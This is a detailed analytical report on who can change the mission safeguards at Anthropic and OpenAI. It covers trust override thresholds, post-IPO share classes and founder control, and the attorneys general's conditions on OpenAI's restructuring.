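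He added that stockholders might control the Trust without ever voting. Trustees who want to delay a profitable model may let the release go ahead if they expect stockholders to respond to a delay by rewriting the Trust and reducing their powers. An outsider would see no clash with investors and could easily mistake the trustees' caution for agreement. The absence of any override is therefore weak evidence of how free the trustees are.

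One commenter replied that "powerless" was a huge overstatement, because powers with legal and political limits are still powers. The commenter would call the Trust powerless only if investors could trivially overrule it, for instance by a simple majority, and compared it to a US president, who is not powerless just because Congress can override a veto. Another commenter answered that a president facing a disciplined opposition with a supermajority might as well have no veto.

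They had the same disagreement about OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. One side thought this showed that a board can have a legal power it cannot use. The other side noted that prediction markets had often put Altman's chance of returning below 50% that week, so the dismissal might have worked if the board had handled it differently. But as a third participant said, the odds may only show that traders didn't know how strong Altman's position was.

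The risk to the Trust depended on who could gather enough votes to change it. If outside investors could reach the threshold alone, the trustees had to worry about investors. If the founders had a blocking share, investors could not change the Trust without them, so the trustees had to worry about losing the founders' support. The second situation is better for the Trust, but it gives the trustees little protection if founders and investors side against them. Stein-Perlman himself later said, tentatively, that the thresholds seemed reasonable, but he still asked to see the trust agreement.

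Fried and Reiter agree that the threat restrains the trustees, but they think this restraint makes the design workable. They call the override a "kill switch". As a warning, they cite the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, whose parent, Unilever, had accepted independent directors it could not remove. In 2021 those directors announced that the brand would stop selling through its Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, and then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, quotes Fried's prediction that Anthropic's trustees will "back off" if investors strongly object, because they do not want to lose their positions.

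Fried and Reiter doubt that investors would use the switch when humanity was really in danger, because investors would not want a catastrophe either and would fear public anger or government intervention. They think investors are most likely to use it against trustees who are being unreasonable.

That is reassuring only if investors can tell the two cases apart. The hardest disputes will probably be about whether a danger is real, with the trustees seeing a serious risk and the investors seeing an expensive overreaction. The investors could then sincerely believe they were removing unreasonable people. Fried and Reiter acknowledge part of this problem, saying that the switch makes trustees more likely to do too little for the mission. Their evidence for the opposite danger, that guardians nobody can remove will do too much, comes from just two companies, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Fried also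 told Gioino that Anthropic's design had yet to face a real test.

### What secrecy prevented

Stein-Perlman objected more to Anthropic's silence about the override than to the override itself. He accepted that some other group might need power over the Trust in case the trustees did something illegitimate. But he could think of no good reason for Anthropic to write "a supermajority" when the documents gave a percentage, and he inferred that the real terms would look bad.

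Another commenter suggested that the terms might be strong, and that Anthropic might not want investors who had just watched the turmoil at OpenAI to dwell on how much power the trustees had. Stein-Perlman answered that Anthropic's leaders sometimes boasted of the Trust's independence. Another objection was that the major investors presumably knew the terms already. None of this settles Anthropic's motive. When the numbers became public, they were higher than a critic might have feared, which counts somewhat against the inference that Anthropic kept them secret because they were weak.

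Uncertainty about the override remained after the thresholds were published in 2024. A percentage is of little use without the list of voting holders, and the certificate's percentages might not have been the ones that applied. Stein-Perlman also worried about a separate provision on who may enforce the trust agreement. Two years later Fried and Reiter, specialists in corporate governance who had read a 2026 version of the certificate, still called the required supermajority "unspecified" and did not discuss the 75% and 85% figures. They may have thought the trust agreement had its own number, or they may have missed the figures.

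Outsiders also sometimes could not tell who was exercising the Trust's powers. The Trust was due to elect a director in the fall of 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice, Jay Kreps, until May 2024. By then Matheny and Christiano had left the Trust, and their seats were still vacant. In January 2026, three of the Trust's five seats were filled.

Stein-Perlman suggested as a compromise that an independent auditor read the trust agreement and publish an opinion. He also asked Anthropic to promise to announce any changes. Such a promise matters for a private company because stockholders who can amend an unpublished agreement may be able to do so without the public knowing.

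The secrecy also affects the comparison with a promise. Anthropic told the public in 2023 that stockholders could override the trustees, but it did not say how large a vote that required. If A had promised to guard B's house "unless enough of my partners object", B could not tell how much A had promised without knowing whether "enough" meant all of the partners or just over half.

On October 22, 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that Anthropic was already courting investors for its public offering. The trust agreement was still secret at the time. Four days later, the company filed its prospectus, which included new classes of stock that changed the vote count. Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together would be able to overrule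 the Trust.

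## Who can change Anthropic's mission safeguards since it went public

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the company raised a record $81.3 billion from the public and another $26 billion in a private sale. A new charter accompanied the offering. The Trust kept its majority of the board seats, and seven co-founders gained a majority of the ordinary stockholder vote. Outside investors can no longer change the mission clause or the Trust through a stockholder vote unless the founders join them or fail to agree.

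### Five classes of stock

Stock usually carries both votes and economic rights, meaning a claim on dividends and on the company's value. Anthropic's new charter separates the votes from the economic rights. The table follows the cover page of the prospectus, and "general vote" means the vote on matters that go to stockholders as a whole.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
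| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary stockholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total while Class F exists | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | The Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
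| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board, with no part in the general vote | None |

Class N holds a large part of the company's value. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) cites the final prospectus, which lists Amazon with 14.6% of all outstanding stock and Google with 13.4%, before a small dilution from extra shares that the underwriting banks could buy. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports a 12% cap on Amazon's stake, which is hard to reconcile with 14.6% unless the cap applies to a narrower measure than all outstanding stock. Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

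### The founders' share

The Founder LLC's members are Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, its president, Daniela Amodei, and five other co-founders: Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Ben Mann is not a member, although the company says it is "still fair" to call him a cofounder (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

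The Class F share keeps its 50.1% no matter how many Class A shares the company issues, so as long as that share exists, new fundraising cannot remove the founders' power to block a vote.

A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the share, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so four people can settle an ordinary stockholder vote. If the founders are deadlocked, the Class A stockholders decide, because the share's votes divide in the same proportions as theirs. For example, if Class A votes 60% for a proposal and 40% against, the founders' 50.1 percentage points split into about 30 for and 20 against, and the proposal gets 60% overall.

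According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Class F ends once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. At least five founders would have to leave first. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, describes the requirement for decisions as a majority of the continuing founders. If only three remained, two of them could direct most of the general vote.

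The founders also have ordinary votes. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.7 billion in all. The following estimate shows roughly what those shares add:

- Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for charity and other work that supports its mission. That implies about 17 billion shares before the offering and 18 billion after it.
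- Amazon, Google and the fund hold about a third of the total as Class N, which leaves at most about 12 billion Class A shares.
- The founders own about 14% of those 12 billion shares, which is worth about 7 points of the general vote.

The seven founders therefore have about 57% of the general vote when they agree, though they own less than a tenth of the company.

Once Class F ends, Class A will hold the whole general vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, with only some seats up for election each year. A hostile buyer therefore could not replace every director at a single annual meeting. This protection would matter most if the Trust had also lost its seats, because the Trust's majority already keeps such a buyer from controlling the board.

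### How the seven board seats are filled

The Trust elects four directors, and the general vote elects three. Those three were to be Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a person the company had not named as of September. Before the offering, preferred stockholders elected their own director, Yasmin Razavi. The founders' share can now decide who fills all three seats the Trust does not control.

Zinner notes that one of the Trust's four seats requires additional approval to fill. If the founders or the other directors can withhold that approval, the Trust freely chooses only three of the seven directors, and its opponents might be able to keep the fourth seat empty.

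Before choosing a new trustee, the trustees must notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee, but this requirement does not give the committee a veto. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee. Nasdaq rules ordinarily call for independent directors on it, but they exempt "controlled companies", and Anthropic is one because the Trust elects most of its board. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, the Trust had one vacancy and four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; national security specialist Richard Fontaine; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

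Trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They act mainly through their directors, whose majority can replace the chief executive.

### Which amendment rules are known

The current thresholds for amending the Trust's terms have not been established. The prospectus's cover page describes each class's ordinary votes but not these thresholds, which should be in the new charter and the trust agreement. The earlier 75% and 85% thresholds may no longer apply, because they came with an alternative set of counts that treated Series A and other preferred stock separately, and the new charter arranges the stock differently.

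| Decision | Whose approval it takes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Electing three directors | Class F and Class A together | Class F decides unless the founders are deadlocked |
| Electing or removing the other four | The Trust, with a further approval for one seat | Trustees decide, but the terms of the further approval are not established |
| Rewording the mission clause | The board, then Class F and Class A | By Delaware's default rule, a majority of each; any higher requirement is not established |
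| Reducing Class T's rights in the charter | The board, Class F and Class A, and Class T | By default, a majority of each; any higher requirement is not established |
| Changing the trust agreement | Whoever the agreement names | Not established |
| Matters reserved for employees | Class E | Neither the full list nor the threshold is established |

Popular AI describes the matters reserved for Class E as "specified protections". The phrase suggests that employees can help defend some part of the structure, but doesn't specify which part. It could be the mission clause, the Trust's seats or Class E's own rights.

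### Voting to reword the mission clause

Suppose the founders want to replace "for the long-term benefit of humanity" with "for the benefit of its customers and the wider economy". Such a revision is plausible, since Willison found that the company had already reworded the clause once after 2021. The example assumes Delaware's default rules and a full board.

1. **The board votes.** The proposal needs four of the seven directors. The founders can expect support from the three directors whom their share elects, so they need one more, and the Trust elected all the rest. If its four directors hold together, the proposal fails. The trustees can also remove a director who is about to defect.
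2. **The stockholders vote.** The Class F share is enough to pass the amendment, even if every Class A holder opposes it.
3. **Any separate class votes take place.** By default, the Trust gets no vote as a stockholder, because the mission clause is not a right belonging to Class T. Amazon and Google get none for the same reason. Employees would vote only if the clause were among their specified protections.
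4. **The company files the amendment with Delaware.** The new wording then takes effect.

The trustee-elected directors can block the amendment only when the board votes on it, so a vacancy among them is dangerous. If one of the Trust's board seats is empty, as one was in October, and the new charter still lets the chief executive break ties, three directors and Dario Amodei's tie-breaking vote could send the amendment to a stockholder vote that the founders are sure to win.

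The founders can also block changes that would strengthen the mission. If the Trust's four directors proposed a stricter clause, such as one that put safety ahead of revenue, the founders could defeat it at the second step. Before the offering, they needed other stockholders' help to defeat an amendment in a simple majority vote. Now four founders acting together can veto any amendment that requires the general vote.

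### Voting to curtail the Trust

If the founders wanted to cut the Trust's seats from four to two by amending the charter, the board would again have to propose the change, and the Trust's directors could refuse. If the 2024 charter's 75% board requirement still applies, any two of those directors could block the proposal.

The general vote would come next. The founders would easily win if it required only a majority, but a supermajority would require votes from other Class A holders. The table shows how much of Class A, including the founders' own shares, would have to vote with the Class F share at several possible thresholds.

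| If the proposal needed | Points needed beyond Class F's 50.1 | Part of Class A that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| A majority | None | None |
| Two-thirds | 16.6 | 33% |
| 75% | 24.9 | 50% |
| 85% | 34.9 | 70% |

The founders' own Class A shares would supply about 7 of those points.

Even if the founders won the general vote, the trustees could still reject the amendment in the separate Class T vote. The Trust therefore has two chances to stop a charter amendment, once through its directors and once through its stock.

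The trust agreement may offer a way around both. If it still lets a supermajority of stockholders override the trustees, the attempt might go as follows:

1. The people with the power to override the trustees amend the agreement, either to replace them or to tell them how to vote.
2. The new or instructed trustees remove the Trust's four directors and elect others.
3. The new board proposes the charter amendment.
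4. The founders' share carries the general vote, and the trustees consent on behalf of Class T.

The existing trustee-elected directors would have no vote at the first step and would be off the board by the third. They could warn the public, or use their majority to replace the chief executive before the change took effect, but replacing him would not by itself take away the founders' votes. If membership in the LLC depends on employment at Anthropic, the directors could in theory end Class F by dismissing five of the seven founders, though this would take at least 90 days.

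Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the Trust no longer holds Class T. KSL quotes the company as aiming to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. That is some protection, but a charter amendment could rewrite those provisions. Whoever held Class T would elect most of the board and could therefore have the amendment proposed, leaving the general vote as the remaining obstacle.

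### Can the founders and employees overrule the Trust?

After reading the prospectus closely, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the Trust. This could mean that the founders' and employees' ordinary votes add up to a supermajority, or that Class E has a special vote for this purpose.

The first meaning is doubtful if the threshold is close to the old ones. The founders have about 57% of the general vote, so a 75% requirement would leave them 18 points short. Employees would need about 4.4 billion Class A shares to make up the difference, almost a quarter of the company. At 85% they would need nearly 7 billion, well over a third. These figures are rough because the share estimate is rough, but employees are unlikely to own that much.

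The second meaning fits the structure better. Class E has no economic value, votes on only a few matters and excludes the founders. One good reason to create such a class is to require a second group's agreement before the founders do something drastic. An override that needed the consent of both Class F and Class E would match what Mowshowitz wrote.

Class E could instead be an extra layer of protection for the Trust. If a change needs the approval of the trustees, the founders and the employees, then employees could help the trustees resist the founders but could not help the founders overrule the trustees. Mowshowitz's reading implies that the employees' consent replaces the trustees' consent rather than adding to it, and the earlier override makes that credible. Without the text of the rule, I would treat the claim as probable but not proven.

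An employee vote may not be much of a check on the founders. Employees work for the founders, and many joined because they trust them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026), and the board gave way. That is a single case at another company, and Anthropic's staff might side with the trustees in a dispute about safety. But Class E is an independent safeguard only if employees would vote against their own leaders.

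### Who approved the new structure

The founders' majority came from a charter amendment that Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve in September 2026, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* first reported. The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) traces the model to Palantir, a data-analysis company whose founders also keep voting control separate from ownership.

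The board had to propose the new charter, so the Trust's directors had a chance to object. In early October, the board had three Trust directors and three stockholders' directors. If that was still the case when it voted, the stockholders' directors could not have reached a majority on their own. Dario Amodei could have broken a tie only if he had no conflict of interest, and he stood to gain a share of the new voting power. So at least one of the Trust's directors probably supported the plan.

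The trustees may not have had a vote. They kept their four seats, so the default rule gave Class T no separate vote, even though the amendment changed whom the trustees would face in a dispute. Amazon and Google had no general vote on the plan because their stock was already non-voting. People who bought shares in November could read the terms and decline to buy, but they could not vote on the terms because the decision had already been made.

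Nobody consulted the public about the amendment. Corporate law didn't require it, and it is hard to say how a company would do so. Still, the amendment changed who can alter a commitment to humanity, and everyone who approved it did so as a director or owner of the company.

### The case for and against founder control

Anthropic defends the arrangement by saying the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company expects to make decisions that may hurt its finances, and a stockholder majority that cared mainly about returns could resist them. The new structure removes that danger while Class F lasts. According to the prospectus, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Amazon and Google hold 28% of the stock but have no general vote.

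Fried and Reiter expected the Trust's trustees to avoid angering investors, who might use the override against them. Class A now has at most 49.9% of the general vote, so investors cannot reach even a simple majority unless the founders agree with them or are deadlocked. If the override still depends on the general vote, the threat to the trustees has largely shifted from investors to the founders.

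Investors can also influence Anthropic through financing contracts. Google and several chip suppliers have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw financing, and Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner points out that these contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not, but adds that this is not evidence that any supplier has used those rights to apply pressure. Anthropic had about $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year after September 30, 2026, so a financing condition could matter more to it than a stockholder vote.

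The objection to founder control is that it replaces a large, divided group of stockholders with seven people who have worked together for years, two of whom are siblings. Four of them can carry the general vote. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which should weaken the temptation to put profit first. But giving those shares away would reduce their 57% share of the general vote by at most about 6 points. They would keep the 50.1% that comes with Class F, so they could hold a majority of the votes while bearing only a small part of the company's losses.

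A company shielded from its investors is also shielded from those who want more caution. The Jerusalem Post cites Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has voting control. Stockholder activists raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings for years, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. Anthropic's founders have a stronger record of concern about safety, but if they became less concerned, the Class A holders could not outvote them.

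In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita, who studies unequal voting rights at Harvard Law School, discuss what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Anthropic's structure relies on the founders and the trustees checking each other, so it works best when only one group wants to weaken the mission. If both wanted the same change, the founders, through their share, and the Trust's directors could together rewrite the mission clause, and under the default rules no other stockholder could stop them.

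The balance will also shift over time because Class F, unlike Class T, depends on people who will eventually leave. When Class F ends, the general vote will pass to the owners of Class A, including buyers of any shares that Amazon and Google have sold by then. Investors will again hold a majority of the stockholder vote, and the Trust's protection will depend on the override terms in force at that point.

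## How OpenAI's restructuring was approved, and who can change its terms now

OpenAI's nonprofit board has restructured the organization twice since 2015. The second time, the board had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and the nonprofit kept more power than the board had planned. The promises the attorneys general obtained are now part of the rules for changing the mission.

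### The nonprofit and the capped-profit company

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit sent to California's attorney general, includes its 2015 certificate of incorporation and its first bylaws. The certificate defined the nonprofit's purpose as funding AI research and technology that would benefit the public, and it ruled out "the private gain of any person".

According to the certificate, the nonprofit has no members, but the bylaws make every director a member while in office. As members, the directors elect and remove one another, vote on amendments to the certificate, and have the sole power to amend the bylaws. The 2017 form lists three directors: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Christopher Clark. Under Delaware's default rule, any two could have voted to rewrite the mission clause, subject to charity law. The nonprofit later replaced that clause with the present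 wording about artificial general intelligence (AGI).

By 2018 the board believed that donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI needed. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, notes that GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. In 2019 the board created a for-profit subsidiary under its own control. The board capped what investors and employees could earn, and any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit transferred some assets to the subsidiary in return for a stake, relying on an independent valuation.

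OpenAI doesn't name any outsider whose consent it needed. It announced the new company in March 2019 and says it also reported the change to California's attorney general, but the filing it cites dates from November 2020.

The mission kept its legal priority over profit. OpenAI told investors that its duty to the mission came first, and that the company might never make a profit and could put all its cash back into research. Investors had therefore agreed to let the directors give up revenue for the mission.

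### The December 2024 plan

Five years later, OpenAI (2024) proposed turning the subsidiary into a PBC that would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science, but it would no longer control the company. The PBC would only have to balance the mission with other interests, as any PBC does.

OpenAI's main reason for restructuring was money. It said that investors would supply the very large sums it needed only in exchange for ordinary shares in a less unusual structure. In a later letter to California, it added that many potential investors had turned it down because of the structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it soon. OpenAI also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing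 the mission. The complaint was accurate, but OpenAI had advertised this restriction as a safeguard in 2019.

### Why two attorneys general had a say

Because a nonprofit has no owners to object if its board gives away something valuable, state attorneys general enforce the charity law that ties its assets to its purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit held a stake in the company and the right to run it, so a plan to reduce either was a matter for these officials.

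Delaware had authority because the nonprofit is incorporated there. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news reports about the plan and before OpenAI had published it. Her office hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company.

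California's claim to authority over OpenAI rested on a state law under which the attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in California, even if they are incorporated elsewhere. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations asked Attorney General Rob Bonta to use this power. Their petition, which the San Francisco Foundation published, cites court decisions from 1964 and 2012 and argues that OpenAI built up its charitable assets in California and had little contact with Delaware.

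OpenAI did not concede this in its reply. It mentioned a dispute over the extent of Bonta's authority but declined to argue it while the two sides were cooperating. The agreement they later signed made the dispute less important, because OpenAI accepted contractual duties to California and agreed that a San Francisco court could settle disagreements about them.

### The May reversal and the October deal

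On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general. Delaware gives the attorneys general more credit, saying that OpenAI changed its plan after their "engagement and prompting."

Under the May plan, the subsidiary would still become a PBC and lose its profit caps. In its letter to California ten days later, OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time, and that a change of mission or a sale would require its consent. The nonprofit would therefore keep control, but the mission would lose its priority because the PBC balancing rule would still apply.

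The attorneys general won back part of that priority in October. OpenAI gave California formal notice of the transaction on October 10 and 13, and the two sides signed an agreement on October 27. Delaware issued a "Statement of No Objection" the next day, and OpenAI completed the change, which it calls a recapitalization because ordinary stock replaced the old capped stakes. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the nonprofit's board approved the terms unanimously, with advice from independent financial advisers.

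OpenAI also had to reach an agreement with Microsoft, its biggest outside investor. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or the verification of AGI, whichever comes first.

Neither state explicitly endorsed the transaction. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) says that Bonta "shall not object", provided that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information. He reserved all his other rights.

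### The conditions and how long they last

California's memorandum binds the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. It has no expiry date and ends only if both parties agree in writing. Delaware secured largely the same commitments, and its announcement mentions no end date either. But several conditions depend on choices the Foundation's board can make later.

| Condition | How long it lasts | Who can alter or waive it |
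|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints all the PBC's directors and can remove them | While the Foundation holds its special Class N stock | The Foundation's board, which may give up the stock |
| The PBC has the same mission as the Foundation | No end date, but the memorandum fixes the Foundation's own mission only "as of the Recapitalization" | The PBC's board and stockholders, with the Foundation's written approval |
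| On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors consider only the mission | No end date | The same people, since the rule is in the PBC's certificate |
| The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and can halt a model's release | No end date | The Foundation's board can change the committee's authority after telling California |
| The committee's chair does not sit on the PBC's board | No end date | The Foundation and the attorneys general |
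| A second Foundation director leaves the PBC's board | Due within a year of the deal, with no minimum term afterward | The Foundation and the attorneys general |
| California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to certain changes | No end date | The Foundation and California's attorney general |

The memorandum has no separate procedure for amendments. The table lists "the Foundation and the attorneys general" on the assumption that parties who can end an agreement together can also relax it together. They wouldn't need a public hearing. The agreement is with the attorney general's office, so a successor could agree to terms that Bonta would have refused.

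The 21-day rule covers a change of control of the PBC, a change to its mission, and a cut in the rights attached to the Foundation's special stock. It also covers moving either headquarters out of California, which matters because the state's authority over charities depends on their doing business or holding assets there. The notice must include all the material facts, or it doesn't count as filed. The attorney general can hire experts to study the change and charge the Foundation for their work.

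The memorandum gives the attorney general a right to advance notice, but it does not say that the attorney general must agree to a change. An attorney general who opposes a change can use the 21 days to negotiate or go to court. Advance notice is weaker than a veto, but much more useful than reading about the change afterward, as California may have done in 2020.

The list covers the mission in the PBC's certificate but omits the one in the Foundation's certificate, which a majority of the Foundation's board can amend by default. Delaware must receive advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might include such an amendment. Charity law would still restrict how the Foundation could use the assets it already had. Because the two missions must be identical, a new mission for the Foundation would also require a matching change at the PBC, which does trigger California's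 21-day notice requirement. That narrows the gap, but the Foundation's board might already have rewritten its own purpose by the time the notice was due.

### Amending the PBC's certificate

The Foundation controls the PBC through OpenAI's Class N common stock, which carries the exclusive right to appoint directors. Anthropic also has stock called Class N, but it ordinarily has no vote.

California's memorandum quotes the PBC's certificate on the decisions that need the Foundation's written approval while it holds this stock:

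- amending the article that states the mission
- amending the company's governance guidelines
- selling the company or its material assets
- issuing more Class N stock
- creating stock that can vote on electing directors, with some exceptions for Class B common stock
- changing the certificate or bylaws, including through a merger, in a way that would "disproportionately and adversely" affect Class N

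The last item might give the Foundation no special right to stop an amendment that harmed every class of stock equally. The other items protect against the most obvious dangers, and the reference to mergers blocks a common way of avoiding an amendment clause.

According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the safety rule is in the same article of the certificate as the mission. If that is correct, the Foundation's approval right covers the safety rule too. Not For Private Gain is a campaign by Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, and staff of two advocacy groups, LASST and Encode AI.

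Suppose some directors want to replace "all of humanity" in the PBC's mission with "our users". The change would go through these steps:

1. The PBC's board proposes the amendment.
2. Stockholders vote on it. Delaware's default is a majority of the outstanding voting stock.
3. The Foundation notifies the attorneys general at least 21 days before it consents.
4. The Foundation's board approves the amendment in writing.
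5. The PBC files the amendment with Delaware.

The first and fourth steps formally give two boards a veto, but nearly the same people sit on both. OpenAI lists eight Foundation directors, including Altman, and two more people joined both boards in July 2026. If nobody has left, the Foundation has ten directors, nine of whom are also directors of the PBC. The exception is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee.

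OpenAI differs most from Anthropic in who must agree to an amendment. To reword Anthropic's mission clause, the founders need the support of at least one director elected by a separate body. At OpenAI, six people who sit on both boards could propose the change as directors of the PBC and then approve it as directors of the Foundation. They owe a different duty in each role, and the memorandum requires annual training on telling the two apart, but the only other people they would have to convince are the stockholders and any attorney general who decides to object.

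### The stockholders' vote to remove directors

The conditions give the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint the PBC's directors, but do not describe its power to remove them as "sole". Not For Private Gain found that this is because the certificate also lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve-month period.

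When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation held 26% of the stock, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. If every share counts equally in a removal vote, it would work out as follows:

- The blocking share is anything above one-third. The Foundation cannot save a director with its own 26% and needs allies with a little over 7% more.
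- The other stockholders hold 74%. To remove a director against the Foundation's wishes, holders of about nine-tenths of that stock must agree.
- Without Microsoft, the others have only 47%. A removal that the Foundation opposes therefore cannot succeed unless Microsoft supports it.

With nine directors on the PBC's board, investors could remove three in a year. The Foundation would appoint the replacements, so investors could not choose them. The threat of removal may still restrain directors who put the mission ahead of revenue, much as the override could restrain Anthropic's trustees. But a two-thirds vote is hard to organize, and the one-third limit gives the Foundation time to respond.

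Dilution makes removal slightly easier. Not For Private Gain (2026) put the value of the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, put the value of the whole company at $852 billion in June. If that valuation still held in September, the Foundation owned about 23%. Removal would then need the support of about 87% of the stock held by others, down from 90%.

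The Foundation holds a warrant that entitles it to more stock if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not published how much stock that would be.

The chief executive has separate protection. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Schizer, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could previously dismiss the chief executive, but bylaws from October 2025 require two-thirds of the PBC's nonemployee directors. Altman is the only employee on the board, so with nine directors, dismissing him would take six of the other eight, and any three of them could block it. The Foundation could remove those three from the PBC's board and appoint replacements, but most of the people making that decision would also be PBC directors.

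### What 2026 has changed, and what a public offering could change

Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not amended the PBC's certificate since the restructuring. The Foundation still held its Class N stock, and there was no public sign that the company had skipped any approval it needed from the Foundation.

The memorandum gave OpenAI a year, until late October, to have a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. As of September, OpenAI had named nobody. The two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. The memorandum also specifies a director who was already serving in 2025, so on a strict reading OpenAI could not meet this condition by recruiting an outsider.

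A public offering may bring the more important change. OpenAI said on June 8, 2026 that it had filed confidential paperwork for one. It had not decided when to go public and said it might wait, because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. By September, Not For Private Gain was describing an offering as reportedly planned for 2027 or sooner.

Companies often adopt a new certificate when they go public, as Anthropic did when it gave its founders a majority of the ordinary stockholder vote. If OpenAI wanted a similar class of stock for Altman or other leaders, it would need the Foundation's written approval for any shares that could vote in director elections. It would also have to notify the attorneys general if the change materially reduced Class N's rights. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the Safety and Security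 Committee's contractual rights will survive a public offering, and for the Foundation to publish any approval it gives.

OpenAI has separately proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. It has not said whether its own stake would come from new or existing shares. If the Foundation supplied the whole stake from its existing shares, its holding would fall from about 23% to 18%, while the holdings of Microsoft and other investors would not change. Issuing new shares would dilute all shareholders in the same proportion and leave the Foundation with about 22%. In either case, Class N shareholders would still appoint the directors, but the Foundation would need more votes from other shareholders to block their removal.

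### The case against the restructuring

The best-known objection came from Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* of April 2025, written when OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control. The letter's central distinction is between building AGI and making sure that AGI benefits everyone, which is OpenAI's legal purpose. A new structure therefore doesn't necessarily serve that purpose just because it would help OpenAI build AGI faster or raise more money for it. The letter argued that the nonprofit's control stopped commercial pressure from taking over, and that the directors would breach their duty to the nonprofit's beneficiaries by giving up that control.

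The May reversal addressed only half of this. In a follow-up letter that month, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the old company's operating agreement had required its directors to put the mission first. Directors of a PBC have that duty only if its certificate of incorporation adds it.

October's safety rule supplied the missing duty for one category of decisions. Not For Private Gain called the result a "substantial improvement" on the first proposal, but said it was still contrary to the charitable mission. It criticized the rule for not expressly covering other decisions in which profit and mission can conflict, such as lobbying. The nonprofit also lost two older protections, its right to profits above the caps and its reserved right to govern AGI. Under the old terms, Microsoft's rights excluded AGI, so OpenAI could have chosen not to sell it.

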